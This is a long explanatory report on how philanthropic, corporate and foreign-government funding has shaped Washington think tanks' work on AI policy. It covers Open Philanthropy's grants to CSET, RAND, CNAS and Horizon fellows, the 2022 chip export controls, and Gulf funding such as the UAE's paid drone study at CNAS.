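An Open Philanthropy staff member investigates and recommends each grant, and Good Ventures or another donor provides the money. For the CSET grant, the funder asked leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking about Matheny, but did not name those leaders because the conversations were effectively reference checks. When success is hard to measure directly, as with reducing the risk of bioterrorism, Coefficient Giving relies more on its staff's judgment than on formal estimates of cost-effectiveness. A few people therefore have a lot of influence. Muehlhauser investigated the grant that founded CSET, recommended several of the gifts to RAND, and for a time sat on Anthropic's board.

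The grants differ in how much they restrict the recipient. According to Open Philanthropy, CNAS once received $101,187 for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on preventing miscalculation over military AI. CNAS could spend that money only on that project. The larger grants to CNAS are for work on AI policy and governance, but CNAS chooses the questions. CSET's general support in 2021 let it choose both the subject and the questions.

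Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend its gifts to RAND. He divided the $10.5 million from October 2023 among a technology policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a new center for China studies and a research fund, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Open Philanthropy had already worked with Matheny and knew his interests, so giving him that freedom posed little risk to its own goals.

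Start-up grants and fellowships can shape a field more than project grants do, because they create jobs and careers, while a project grant typically ends with a report. The grant that launched CSET paid for a team that could publish, testify and train younger analysts for years, and it gave other donors an institution to support.

Fellowships work in a similar way on a smaller scale. The Horizon Institute for Public Service offers fellows $113,000 a year, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, so the $116,744 for Scharre's work would cover roughly one year's pay for a fellow. But a former fellow may stay in government for decades. One of Horizon's early fellows soon became a permanent employee of the Senate Commerce Committee.

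### Horizon's fellows

Horizon trains experts in AI and biotechnology and places them in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. It began as a project of Open Philanthropy, which says it set aside $2,869,940 for a technology policy fellowship in 2022. The money went to the fellows, some of the host organizations and the program's running costs, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. The hosts included CSIS, CSET and the federal agency that defends civilian computer networks. Horizon's founders ran the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they set up their own nonprofit.

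A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits cover the salaries of people they lend to the government. Supporters of the program argue that Washington needs the help. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* says the institute closes a gap between highly qualified technical experts and the government. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, has said he hopes agencies will one day have enough expertise of their own to make such fellowships unnecessary. Meanwhile, an office that would otherwise have no AI specialist may find it hard to refuse a free one.

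Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon was independent of Open Philanthropy, but did not say how much of its money still came from there. In tax filings, funders reported $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, according to Grantable, and about 40% came from Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy's political arm. Nearly all the rest passed through organizations such as the National Philanthropic Trust, which manage accounts for donors and send out grants in their own names. Moskovitz and Tuna's share could therefore be from about 40% to nearly all of the total.

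Horizon also spent only about $9.7 million over three years, according to its filings, so it has probably saved enough to run for several more years. Those savings should protect it if a funder objects to something it does.

### Politico's 2023 investigations

In fall 2023, Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon described Horizon and the think tank grants as parts of one network. His first major article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), found Horizon fellows in the offices of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's main allies on AI legislation. Other fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments. At least two fellows attended a Senate forum on AI in September that was closed to the press and the public.

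Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the congressional ethics office, called for full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He suspected that Open Philanthropy was using Horizon to mask its role.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that the philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, even before Horizon became a separate organization. Zwetsloot said Horizon did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. The Senate offices that answered said that fellows worked under supervision or that the senator made the decisions.

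The record on screening is mixed. Open Philanthropy wrote in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks," but it also said in the same document that it valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Even without screening, a fellowship that advertised an interest in catastrophic risks would attract many applicants who worried about them.

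Politico also reported that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher, had circulated a detailed plan in April 2023 for requiring licenses to develop advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members, and asked recipients to keep it and its authorship off the public internet. RAND explained that the document was unfinished. Alstott had written that it was "not a RAND report," so RAND's published rules on research quality may not have applied to it. RAND received its $5.5 million gift the same month, but the timing doesn't show that the money prompted the proposal.

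In December Bordelon reported that RAND staff had helped write parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models. He had also obtained a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees worried that the think tank had become a vehicle for effective altruism. RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday answered that RAND exists to do research and share it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). Hiday had earlier said that strict rules kept funders from influencing RAND's findings.

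That answer covers only the independence of RAND's conclusions, and Bordelon's main complaint was about its agenda. He told his colleague Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions to its money beyond naming an area of work. But he had found that the money made policy experts reluctant to publicly criticize Open Philanthropy's focus on existential risk. He also said that even critics thought most effective altruists sincerely believed in the danger.

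### Questions from Congress

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee from both parties, led by Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency setting up the government's new AI Safety Institute. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) described the letter as a request for details about funding and oversight.

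NIST staff had told the committee on 2 November that the agency planned to give research money to two outside groups without apparent competition, according to Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023). NIST did not mention the plan at a public session later that month or at a briefing for congressional staff in December. The letter named neither group, but two people with knowledge of the matter told Politico that RAND was one of them. In a footnote, the lawmakers cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research without academic peer review.

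NIST responded that it was exploring a competitive process and had not decided anything. RAND did not answer Politico's questions about the partnership. The lawmakers had a strong case regardless of their views on effective altruism, because an open competition would have let NIST compare RAND's methods with other applicants'. Nobody showed that Open Philanthropy's gifts had won RAND special treatment.

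On 13 September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent Matheny a harsher letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He asked what RAND had done on the executive order and who had worked on it. He pointed out that the order contained all six policies that a senior RAND official had recommended to the Senate, and that Matheny also sat on Horizon's board.

Parts of the letter were wrong or tendentious. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies, when it mainly advised Moskovitz and Tuna, and he presented the order as a plan to censor Americans' speech. The overlap between the order and RAND's recommendations is better evidence of RAND's influence, but officials who agreed with RAND for their own reasons could have written a similar text. In 2025, when Fox News renewed the accusation that Matheny had brought effective altruism into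 government, RAND said that he had "no role" in crafting the order, a denial that does not cover his staff.

### Ties to Anthropic

Anthropic did not exist when Open Philanthropy founded CSET, so the funder cannot have begun its work in Washington to help the company. But by 2023 the two had several close ties:

- Moskovitz had joined Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led the round.
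- Muehlhauser was one of the four members of Anthropic's board.
- Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He had also shared a home with her brother Dario, its chief executive.
- Matheny had become one of the five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

Open Philanthropy also had ties to OpenAI, which it gave $30 million in 2017 for work on AI safety. Levine stressed that this was a grant, not an investment.

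Moskovitz promised to give any returns from Anthropic to his philanthropic work. In 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy said Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's role and found him a "financially disinterested trustee."

Some of these ties later loosened. Matheny left the trust in December 2023, so Cruz's information was out of date when he raised the connection nine months later, and Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in 2024. Other ties grew closer. Karnofsky went to work for Anthropic in 2025. In June of that year, CNAS's chief executive, Richard Fontaine, joined the trust and CNAS received its $8.3 million grant. Nothing suggests that the two events were connected.

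Moskovitz's transfer stops him from profiting personally, but his charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Friendship and marriage can also affect judgment, even when no money is involved. The funders' safeguards do little about either problem.

How much the ties matter depends partly on whether the network's preferred policies would help Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply. Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden those companies and leave smaller rivals alone. Alstott and Matheny recommended licensing, which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed in June 2023, saying it looked like "picking winners."

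Chip export controls are a harder case, because Anthropic supports them. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Matheny, while at the White House, hired Benjamin Buchanan from CSET under the same 1970 law that Horizon uses. Buchanan then helped design the Biden administration's controls. The article noted that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic around the time the two men entered government.

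Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule, answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. The documents also weaken the comparison with Horizon, because the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month for the salary it kept paying Buchanan, so CSET's donors did not pay for his time at the White House. The Examiner produced no evidence that Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy or Anthropic had asked Buchanan for anything.

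## Did effective altruist money push think tanks toward existential risk or China hawkishness?

Critics say that effective altruist money changed what security think tanks tell Washington, but they disagree about how. Some say it made the think tanks preoccupied with remote catastrophes, such as an AI system that escapes human control. Others say it made them hawkish on China, which they treat as a rival to outcompete or deny technology. Critics have accused RAND of both.

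The claim that effective altruist money pushed think tanks toward existential risk is somewhat at odds with the claim that it made them more hawkish on China. When Open Philanthropy paid for the launch of CSET, it warned that security officials who pursued only technological superiority could make accidents and arms races more likely. A donor with that worry might not want a race with China, though its funding could still have helped start one.

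### Who makes the charges

The best-known version of the charge that effective altruist money pushed think tanks toward existential risk is Politico's 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. In it, the AI researcher Deborah Raji called the network's focus on speculative harms "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing." She feared that lawmakers would neglect harms AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that Congress rarely pays attention to technology for long, so time spent on extinction could use up the only chance to pass a law.

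Some on the right now make a harsher version of this charge. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), an article by Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that opposes online censorship, describes donors who support both the safety groups that study AI's dangers and the journalists who cover them. It argues that the resulting fear gives those groups power over what AI systems may say. The article names RAND as a partner of the testing group METR, but objects to RAND's federal money, not its philanthropic gifts.

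Accusations of China hawkishness came from the left. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) argued that longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future and overlap heavily with effective altruists, had been key players in the October 2022 chip export controls. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) said CSET appeared to have directed those controls.

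Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, made a more detailed case in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. People who worried about AI safety had proposed limiting access to computing power to prevent misuse of advanced AI. Triolo argued that around 2021 and 2022 they began to apply the idea mainly to China. He called CSET an early driver of this shift and said that its former staff had heavily influenced Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser.

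People inside the AI safety movement have made similar criticisms. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* puts most of the blame on technology companies, but it names CSET and RAND among the organizations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. The journalist Yi-Ling Liu based the article on a paper she wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and others. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Effective altruists have also argued about the controls online. Some called them a declaration of hostility that would start an arms race, and others replied that CSET had spent its early years correcting exaggerated accounts of Chinese AI.

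Effective altruist donors have been accused of both provoking China and appeasing it. A commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation makes the second accusation, that effective altruists "think we should let China win the AI race."

### What the four think tanks publish

The best way to test whether effective altruist money pushed think tanks toward writing about catastrophic risk would be to sort every AI publication from CSET, RAND, CNAS and the Institute for Progress by subject, then compare the results with those of similar think tanks that never took the money. Nobody appears to have done this. The table below is a much weaker substitute. It lists work that journalists, critics or the think tanks themselves have singled out, so it shows the range of subjects but not how much each think tank wrote about any of them.

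| Think tank | Catastrophic risk | Chips, talent, military AI and China |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Senate testimony by its executive director on long-term AI risk | Studies of AI talent, data and chip supply chains; an analysis of almost 3,000 Chinese military tenders; papers for and against export controls |
| RAND | Senate testimony on existential risk; a report on AI and biological weapons; calls for licensing | Research on chip performance; essays on the AI race and international security |
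| CNAS | Paul Scharre's case for licensing advanced AI | A project on preventing miscalculation over military AI |
| Institute for Progress | No example cited | Estimates of American and Chinese chip production |

The claim that effective altruist money pushed think tanks toward existential risk fits CSET least. Open Philanthropy supplied most of CSET's money, but little of CSET's work has been about extinction. Helen Toner, its interim executive director, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization rooted in effective altruism, that CSET began in 2019 by studying the talent, data and chips that go into AI progress. Its later analysis of Chinese military tenders found universities and small companies winning work alongside the large state-owned arms makers.

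RAND is a better example of donor influence. Open Philanthropy gave it money in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI, and that September Jeff Alstott of RAND testified to a Senate panel about existential risk, especially from biological weapons. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul." The donor clearly influenced RAND's agenda, as donors of project money usually do. RAND's spokesperson answered that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. RAND is large enough to do both, but that does not address Venkatasubramanian's concern about Congress's limited attention.

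The word "remote" is also disputable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that gave even odds of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect this within a decade. If they are right, the donors were early, and the think tanks those donors funded had a head start on a subject that other funders had neglected.

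### Chip export controls since 2018

The China charge is easier to test, because both the proposals and the rules have dates.

| Date | What officials did | What funded groups and their alumni did |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cut off the Chinese phone maker ZTE from American suppliers | CSET did not exist yet |
| 2019 | Put Huawei on the Entity List, a trade blacklist; began working with the Netherlands to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines from China | CSET opened and began studying chip supply chains |
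| 2020 | Extended the controls on Huawei to foreign-made chips; blacklisted the chipmaker SMIC | CSET published recommendations on AI export controls; its director, Jason Matheny, urged Congress to seek joint controls with allies on chipmaking equipment |
| 2021 | Began drafting equipment controls under Biden | Saif Khan of CSET argued for controls in the Senate; he, Matheny and other CSET staff joined the administration |
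| 2022 | Approved the plan early in the year; announced broad controls on AI chips and equipment on 7 October | CNAS received its first large grant in July; two CSET fellows questioned the goals of export controls in November |
| 2023 | Banned the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China | RAND received its first large gifts |
| December 2024 – January 2025 | Restricted advanced memory chips; issued the Diffusion Framework for chip sales worldwide | CSET's Toner opposed lifting the controls |
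| 2025 | Banned Nvidia's H20 chip in April; dropped the Diffusion Framework in May; allowed H20 sales again in July and sales of the stronger H200 in December | A RAND researcher warned that an even better chip under discussion would far exceed the 2023 limits |
| 2026 | Set terms for H200 sales in January; clarified in May that Chinese companies abroad also need licenses for the best chips | The Institute for Progress estimated Chinese chip output |

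The first Trump administration started the export controls and worked out how to enforce them. Its early action against Huawei failed because companies argued that goods shipped from abroad were not American exports. In 2020 officials turned to the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made anywhere if their production depends on American technology. Chris McGuire, who then led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, told The Wire China that this had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off."

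People from CSET then turned those tools into a much broader policy. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions outside government in working out what the controls might look like. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Khan had co-written CSET reports calling for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. All three then joined the Biden administration, and several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the October 2022 rules. Jacobin was right about CSET's importance, although it had to infer much of what former officials later confirmed.

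Effective altruist money cannot have influenced the 2022 controls through CNAS or RAND. Biden approved the controls months before CNAS received its first large grant, and RAND's large gifts began in 2023. Only later rules, such as the Diffusion Framework, came after Open Philanthropy had funded all three think tanks.

According to Toner, CSET's proposals were also narrower than the final policy. She said CSET had concentrated on chipmaking equipment because only a few firms make the most important machines and China could not easily replace them. She considers controls on the chips themselves a harder call. The Wire China describes the reports by Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan as covering chips too, so the difference may be one of emphasis. The ban on chip sales surprised the industry most. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis called it "a strangling."

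Officials also had their own motives. According to The Wire China, Biden wanted the controls kept narrow but told his staff to "go for the jugular" in the broader technological competition with China. China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 made officials hurry. Schmidt's commission had recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips, but Sullivan announced that September that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) describe the resulting restrictions as sweeping because they reached American-made chip equipment anywhere in the world.

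Since 2025 the network has lost several arguments it had won under Biden. The Trump administration closed the White House directorate that had helped design the controls, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang lobbied the president directly. The January 2026 rule caps H200 shipments to China at half of the chip's American sales. That could still give China nearly 900,000 chips of that class, about twice what its own factories were expected to make in 2026, according to Lawfare. Philanthropic funding continued throughout, so access to the people in power seems to have mattered more than money.

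### Nvidia and the "doomers"

In 2025 Nvidia used the accusation against a rule introduced by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, that would have put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of Chinese ones. Nvidia presented the idea as left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers," a label for people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. The label grew out of arguments about effective altruism, and it let the company treat a dispute about trade with China as one about science fiction. Banks called his proposal an "America First amendment," and Nvidia's campaign startled Republicans who supported the proposal.

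The Commerce Department also reportedly removed a staff member whom RAND had partly funded. Critics saw this as proof that the network had reached the agency that writes the export rules. But most of RAND's money is federal, so its support alone does not show that effective altruists paid.

David Feith, a Republican who worked on China policy in both Trump administrations, replied that the controls had Republican national security origins. The timeline supports this for the years before 2021, but his claim is weaker for the October 2022 rules, which Democrats issued with a good deal of help from CSET alumni. Feith also had a stake in defending the policy because he had been the senior director for technology at the National Security Council until Trump fired him in April 2025.

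Effective altruist money could have pushed think tanks toward both, because effective altruists and national security hawks want the same policy for different reasons. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* notes that both groups tend to see export controls as a way to limit China's military use of AI. An official who hears the same advice from both may not know or care which group proposed it first.

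### Does belief in superintelligence explain both positions?

Beliefs about AI may explain the think tanks' views better than money does. Someone who expects AI to become far more capable than people within a few years has reason to fear both losing control of it and China getting it first. Donors who take that prospect seriously would tend to fund people who do too. Some of those people would be China hawks even if no donor wanted an AI race with China.

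Sullivan and Tal Feldman argued in Foreign Affairs in January 2026 that the right chip policy depends largely on whether AI progress will accelerate toward superintelligence or level off for a long time. If it accelerates, they argued, rivals will struggle to copy the technology quickly, and the United States should tighten controls on the whole chip supply chain as far as it can enforce them.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) accepts that reasoning but expects AI progress to plateau. It argues that AI models are becoming commodities that differ mainly in price and ease of use, and that strict controls mostly shut American companies out of the Chinese market and help Chinese chipmakers fill it. Nvidia was not on Brookings's donor list for the year to June 2025, so there is no obvious commercial reason for the article's conclusion.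 But progress has not plateaued. By June 2026 Feith was citing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning of what was coming, and the article's logic would now favor tighter controls.

The history of the 2022 chip export controls partly supports the explanation that these views came from belief rather than funding. Brookings quotes the historian Chris Miller, who traces the controls to the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. The administration publicly cited weapons and surveillance as its reasons. Toner pointed out that drones and face recognition don't need enormous clusters of data center chips, so the most plausible reason was to prevent China from building very advanced AI.

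However, people can believe that more chips produce better AI without believing that superintelligence is near. The October 2022 rules came out a month before ChatGPT, and Brookings dates most talk of superintelligence to after ChatGPT's release. The explanation therefore fits the 2023 update and the Diffusion Framework better than the original controls.

It also fits the split within the Trump administration. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) "a distraction." David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, wanted the world to run on American technology, which meant selling more of it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects such systems soon and wants tighter controls. In 2024 he proposed that a group of democracies use a lead in chips to make other countries accept their terms, and credited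 the idea to a RAND draft, according to Transformer.

Yet some people who take superintelligence just as seriously oppose racing to build it. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing is dangerous because the United States might lose, the competition might start a war, and the winner might lose control of what it built. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Transformer similarly reports that China's national AI plan focuses on spreading AI through industry and does not mention superintelligence.

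Two people who both expect superintelligence by 2030 can want opposite policies. Someone who thinks that engineers will probably keep it under control and that Chinese dominance is the worst outcome will want the biggest possible American lead. Someone who thinks nobody can control it yet will want both countries to slow down. Chip controls can appeal to both people, since they slow China without necessarily speeding up the United States, but a national crash program appeals only to the first.

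Hawks don't need that belief either. In his Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) bases his argument for controls on three concerns: economic growth, precision warfare and the power that AI gives to police states. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI plan, told The Wire China that the real aim was ordinary economic competition and that the military argument was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves."

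### Disagreement among grantees, agreement without grants

CSET is where a party line would most likely appear if the donors had wanted one, but its staff have disagreed in public about export controls. A month after the October 2022 controls, Schneider (2022) interviewed Emily Weinstein and Tim Hwang, two CSET fellows who had written a paper on whether the government's goals for export controls were clear. They discussed how such controls had hurt some American industries. Two other CSET researchers wrote *The Limits of the China Chip Ban* with Charles Kupchan for Foreign Affairs (Dohmen, Feldgoise and Kupchan). Khan, their former colleague, had helped to design that ban.

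Toner's position is somewhere between them. She told Fortune in January 2025 that she had "mixed feelings" about the controls and that it was an open question whether they were wise, but that the United States had already borne the consequences and should not reverse course (Goldman 2025, *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip*).

RAND has also published opposing views. In a 2025 RAND collection on the AI race, Sarah Kreps argued that developing artificial general intelligence faster could make relations between nuclear powers more stable. In the same collection, James Fearon doubted that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure protecting a country's nuclear weapons. If he is right, the race matters less than both its supporters and opponents think.

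Plenty of people outside the network are at least as hawkish as its members. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected when the administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales (Nextgov, *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership*, 2025). Security experts and officials from Trump's first term called that decision "a strategic misstep" in a letter quoted by Phenomenal World (2025). Matt Pottinger, a former Trump adviser on Asia, told Congress that H200 sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization" (BusinessWorld, *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*). In January 2026, Republicans and Democrats on a House committee approved a bill to ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least two years (Bloomberg Government, *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After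 Nvidia’s China Win*, 2026).

The story of an AI race with China is also older than the grants. In a sponsored article soon after China published its national AI plan in 2017, CSIS and the defense contractor Booz Allen described the rivalry as a defining moment for the United States. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that regulation could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Jacobin blamed effective altruists in 2023 and 2024 but now puts more of the blame on the industry. Its *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) calls the story a convenient shield against efforts to limit the companies' power.

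Feith, a Republican who reached his position independently, works at the Hudson Institute, which takes money from defense contractors and does not appear in Transformer's account of the effective altruist network. His testimony nevertheless relies on the Institute for Progress, which has received effective altruist funding from Open Philanthropy. He cites its estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with about 6.89 million for the United States, or roughly 1% to 2% as many. Khan, who helped design Biden's controls, is among those credited with the estimate.

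### What the record supports

Open Philanthropy's money gave Washington more research on catastrophic AI risk than it would otherwise have had, most visibly at RAND. Nobody has shown that this research displaced work on present harms. At CSET, Open Philanthropy mainly funded research on chips, talent and the Chinese military.

The strongest evidence on China is the career path of a few specialists at CSET, which Open Philanthropy paid to set up. CSET gave them the time and standing to work out a policy, and they then joined the government and carried it out. Without CSET, the United States would probably have restricted Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers anyway, since it had already begun to. It is much less certain that it would have banned AI chip sales to all of China as early as 2022.

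That makes the donor partly responsible for the chip controls but doesn't show that it asked for them. No public document shows Open Philanthropy telling CSET, RAND or CNAS to take a hard line on China, and the worry it stated in 2019 was a reason not to take one. Perspective filtering could still have worked in its usual way. The donor would have chosen people who took powerful AI seriously, and those people would have reached their own conclusions about China, some of which the donor may have doubted.

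## Foreign governments and the Gulf chip deals

Foreign governments gave leading American think tanks more than $25 million in 2024, over three times as much as defense contractors did. Many of these governments want something from Washington, such as a trade agreement, weapons or a promise of protection. The Gulf monarchies also want advanced AI chips, and since 2023 they have generally needed American permission to buy them.

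### Donors and recipients

The United Arab Emirates has given think tanks more than any other foreign government since 2019, about $20 million. According to Responsible Statecraft, it gave over $3 million in 2024, while Qatar gave over $1.2 million and Saudi Arabia $620,000. The three Gulf monarchies together supplied about a fifth of that year's total. American allies supplied much of the rest, and Canada, the United Kingdom and Japan were among the largest donors.

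The Quincy Institute counted at least $110 million given to think tanks by 54 countries from 2019 to 2023, and allies were also prominent among the donors. The UAE gave $16.7 million, the United Kingdom $15.5 million and Qatar $9.1 million. The Atlantic Council received $20.8 million, Brookings $17.1 million and the German Marshall Fund, which works on relations with Europe, $16.1 million. The Atlantic Council's average of about $4 million a year equals 8% of the money on its 2025 donor list, close to the share it got from contractors. Brookings's average is between 3% and 4% of its yearly budget of almost $100 million.

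The real sums are probably larger. Of the 75 think tanks the institute now tracks, 30 name no donors. Ben Freeman, who co-created its funding tracker, said in The Signal's *A 'known unknown'* (2025) that the true Emirati figure could easily be two or three times as high, because the UAE often appears in a top donation range with no upper limit. However, the institute also counts money from NATO and the United Nations, which are not foreign governments.

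The UAE spends far more on lobbyists than on think tanks. Michel (2024) reported in *Infiltrating America*, written for the Human Rights Foundation, that the UAE paid registered American lobbyists over $40 million in 2022 alone. That is more than twice the UAE funding for think tanks that the tracker recorded over five years. Freeman argues that the two kinds of spending work together, because lobbyists are more persuasive when they bring a congressional office a think tank report rather than only a request.

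### The 2014 investigation

In September 2014 The New York Times reported that more than a dozen Washington think tanks had taken tens of millions of dollars from foreign governments while promoting policies that often matched the donors' priorities. The article, *Foreign Powers Buy Influence at Think Tanks* (Lipton, Williams and Confessore, 2014), found at least $92 million in gifts and commitments to 28 organizations over four years.

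The reporters' most detailed evidence concerned Norway, a NATO ally whose unusually broad open-records laws let them read its agreements and emails with think tanks. They had no such access to Emirati or Qatari files, so Norway may look worse than other donors only because its records are more open.

Norway signed a $5 million agreement with the Center for Global Development, which studies poverty and foreign aid. According to the project documents, Norway wanted the center to persuade officials to double American spending on protecting forests abroad, to $500 million a year. The center later reported that it had helped arrange a meeting with Treasury officials and that a White House advisory commission had used language from its Norwegian-funded research. When the reporters showed the emails to Todd Moss, the center's chief operating officer, he said "Yikes" and promised to consult lawyers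 about whether the center should have registered as a foreign agent.

Many environmentalists shared Norway's goal, and the center's researchers may have too. But Norway had paid for a change in American policy as well as a study of forests, and the officials who met the center's staff may not have known that.

Norway influenced the agenda at CSIS. John Hamre, the center's president, recalled that he had not known what the "High North" was until Norwegian officials briefed him on the Arctic. Norway then paid for an Arctic program at the center. In 2013 CSIS scholars urged the United States to increase its military presence in the region and protect energy exploration there, as Norway wanted. The scholars may have believed what they wrote, but CSIS took up the subject because Norway had an interest in it and offered to pay.

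Qatar was Brookings' largest foreign donor and had agreed to give it $14.8 million over four years. Part of the money supported a Brookings center in Doha. Saleem Ali, an early visiting fellow there, said his interviewers told him he could not criticize the Qatari government in his papers. Brookings replied that funders did not influence its work, and pointed to reports from Doha that questioned Qatar's education reforms and its support for militants in Syria. Those reports are good evidence against a complete ban on criticism, at least in later years, but they don't show what other researchers there decided to leave out.

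### The think tanks' answer

Brookings' managing director, William Antholis, told the Times that if scholars helped Norway, it was because their own research had led them to the same position. Hamre said he discussed countries such as Japan and the UAE with officials all the time but never represented those countries. A CSIS spokesman said its agreements with governments gave scholars the final say over their positions, but conceded that some lacked this clause.

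The next month, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Debate Over Foreign Funding of U.S. Think Tanks* (2014), an essay by a specialist who had advised think tanks for 25 years, offered a fuller defense. It argued that the reporters had confused research with lobbying, that a think tank depends on its reputation and would not risk it for one donor among many, and that scholars at the same institution often disagree. The essay also pointed out that some of the lawyers the Times quoted might gain clients from the article, and that Russia and other repressive governments were citing it to justify their own restrictions on foreign-funded groups.

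The point about reputation would be stronger if readers could see what donors had asked for, but the think tanks did not publish their agreements. Having many donors also protects the whole organization better than it protects a program that one government pays for. Norway, for example, needed CSIS to have an Arctic program, whether or not everyone at CSIS agreed with Norway.

The essay's proposed remedy was more general support from donors, which would prevent agreements like the one about forests but not perspective filtering.

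### The drone study

In 2016 the UAE wanted American attack drones. The Obama administration had blocked some sales because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 countries to limit exports of missiles and large drones. The UAE paid CNAS $250,000 for a study of the regime, according to The Intercept's *Hacked Emails Show UAE Building Close Relationship With D.C. Think Tanks* (2017).

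On 24 June 2016 Michèle Flournoy, then CNAS's chief executive, sent Yousef al-Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, a proposal for a study of the benefits and costs of the UAE joining the regime. "Please let us know whether this is what you had in mind," she wrote. On 11 July she told him CNAS could do it for $250,000, and its invoice was dated the next day. That November Ilan Goldenberg, who ran CNAS's Middle East program, reminded Otaiba about the second payment.

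Goldenberg sent Otaiba the finished study in February 2017, and Otaiba passed it to senior people in the Emirati government and military. In May the ambassador thanked CNAS, writing, "I think it will help push the debate in the right direction," and adding that it might support the arguments of some drone manufacturers. In June CNAS argued in a separate paper that American reluctance to sell drones "harms U.S. interests in tangible ways," partly because countries such as the UAE were buying from China instead.

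CNAS confirmed that it had accepted the money for the private study. Its spokesman, Neal Urwitz, said that the research had also supported an existing drone project, that both papers gave the scholars' own views, and that CNAS had disclosed the UAE as a donor on its website and in testimony to Congress. The emails came from hackers who may have had links to Russia. The hackers chose which emails to release, so others might give a more favorable picture.

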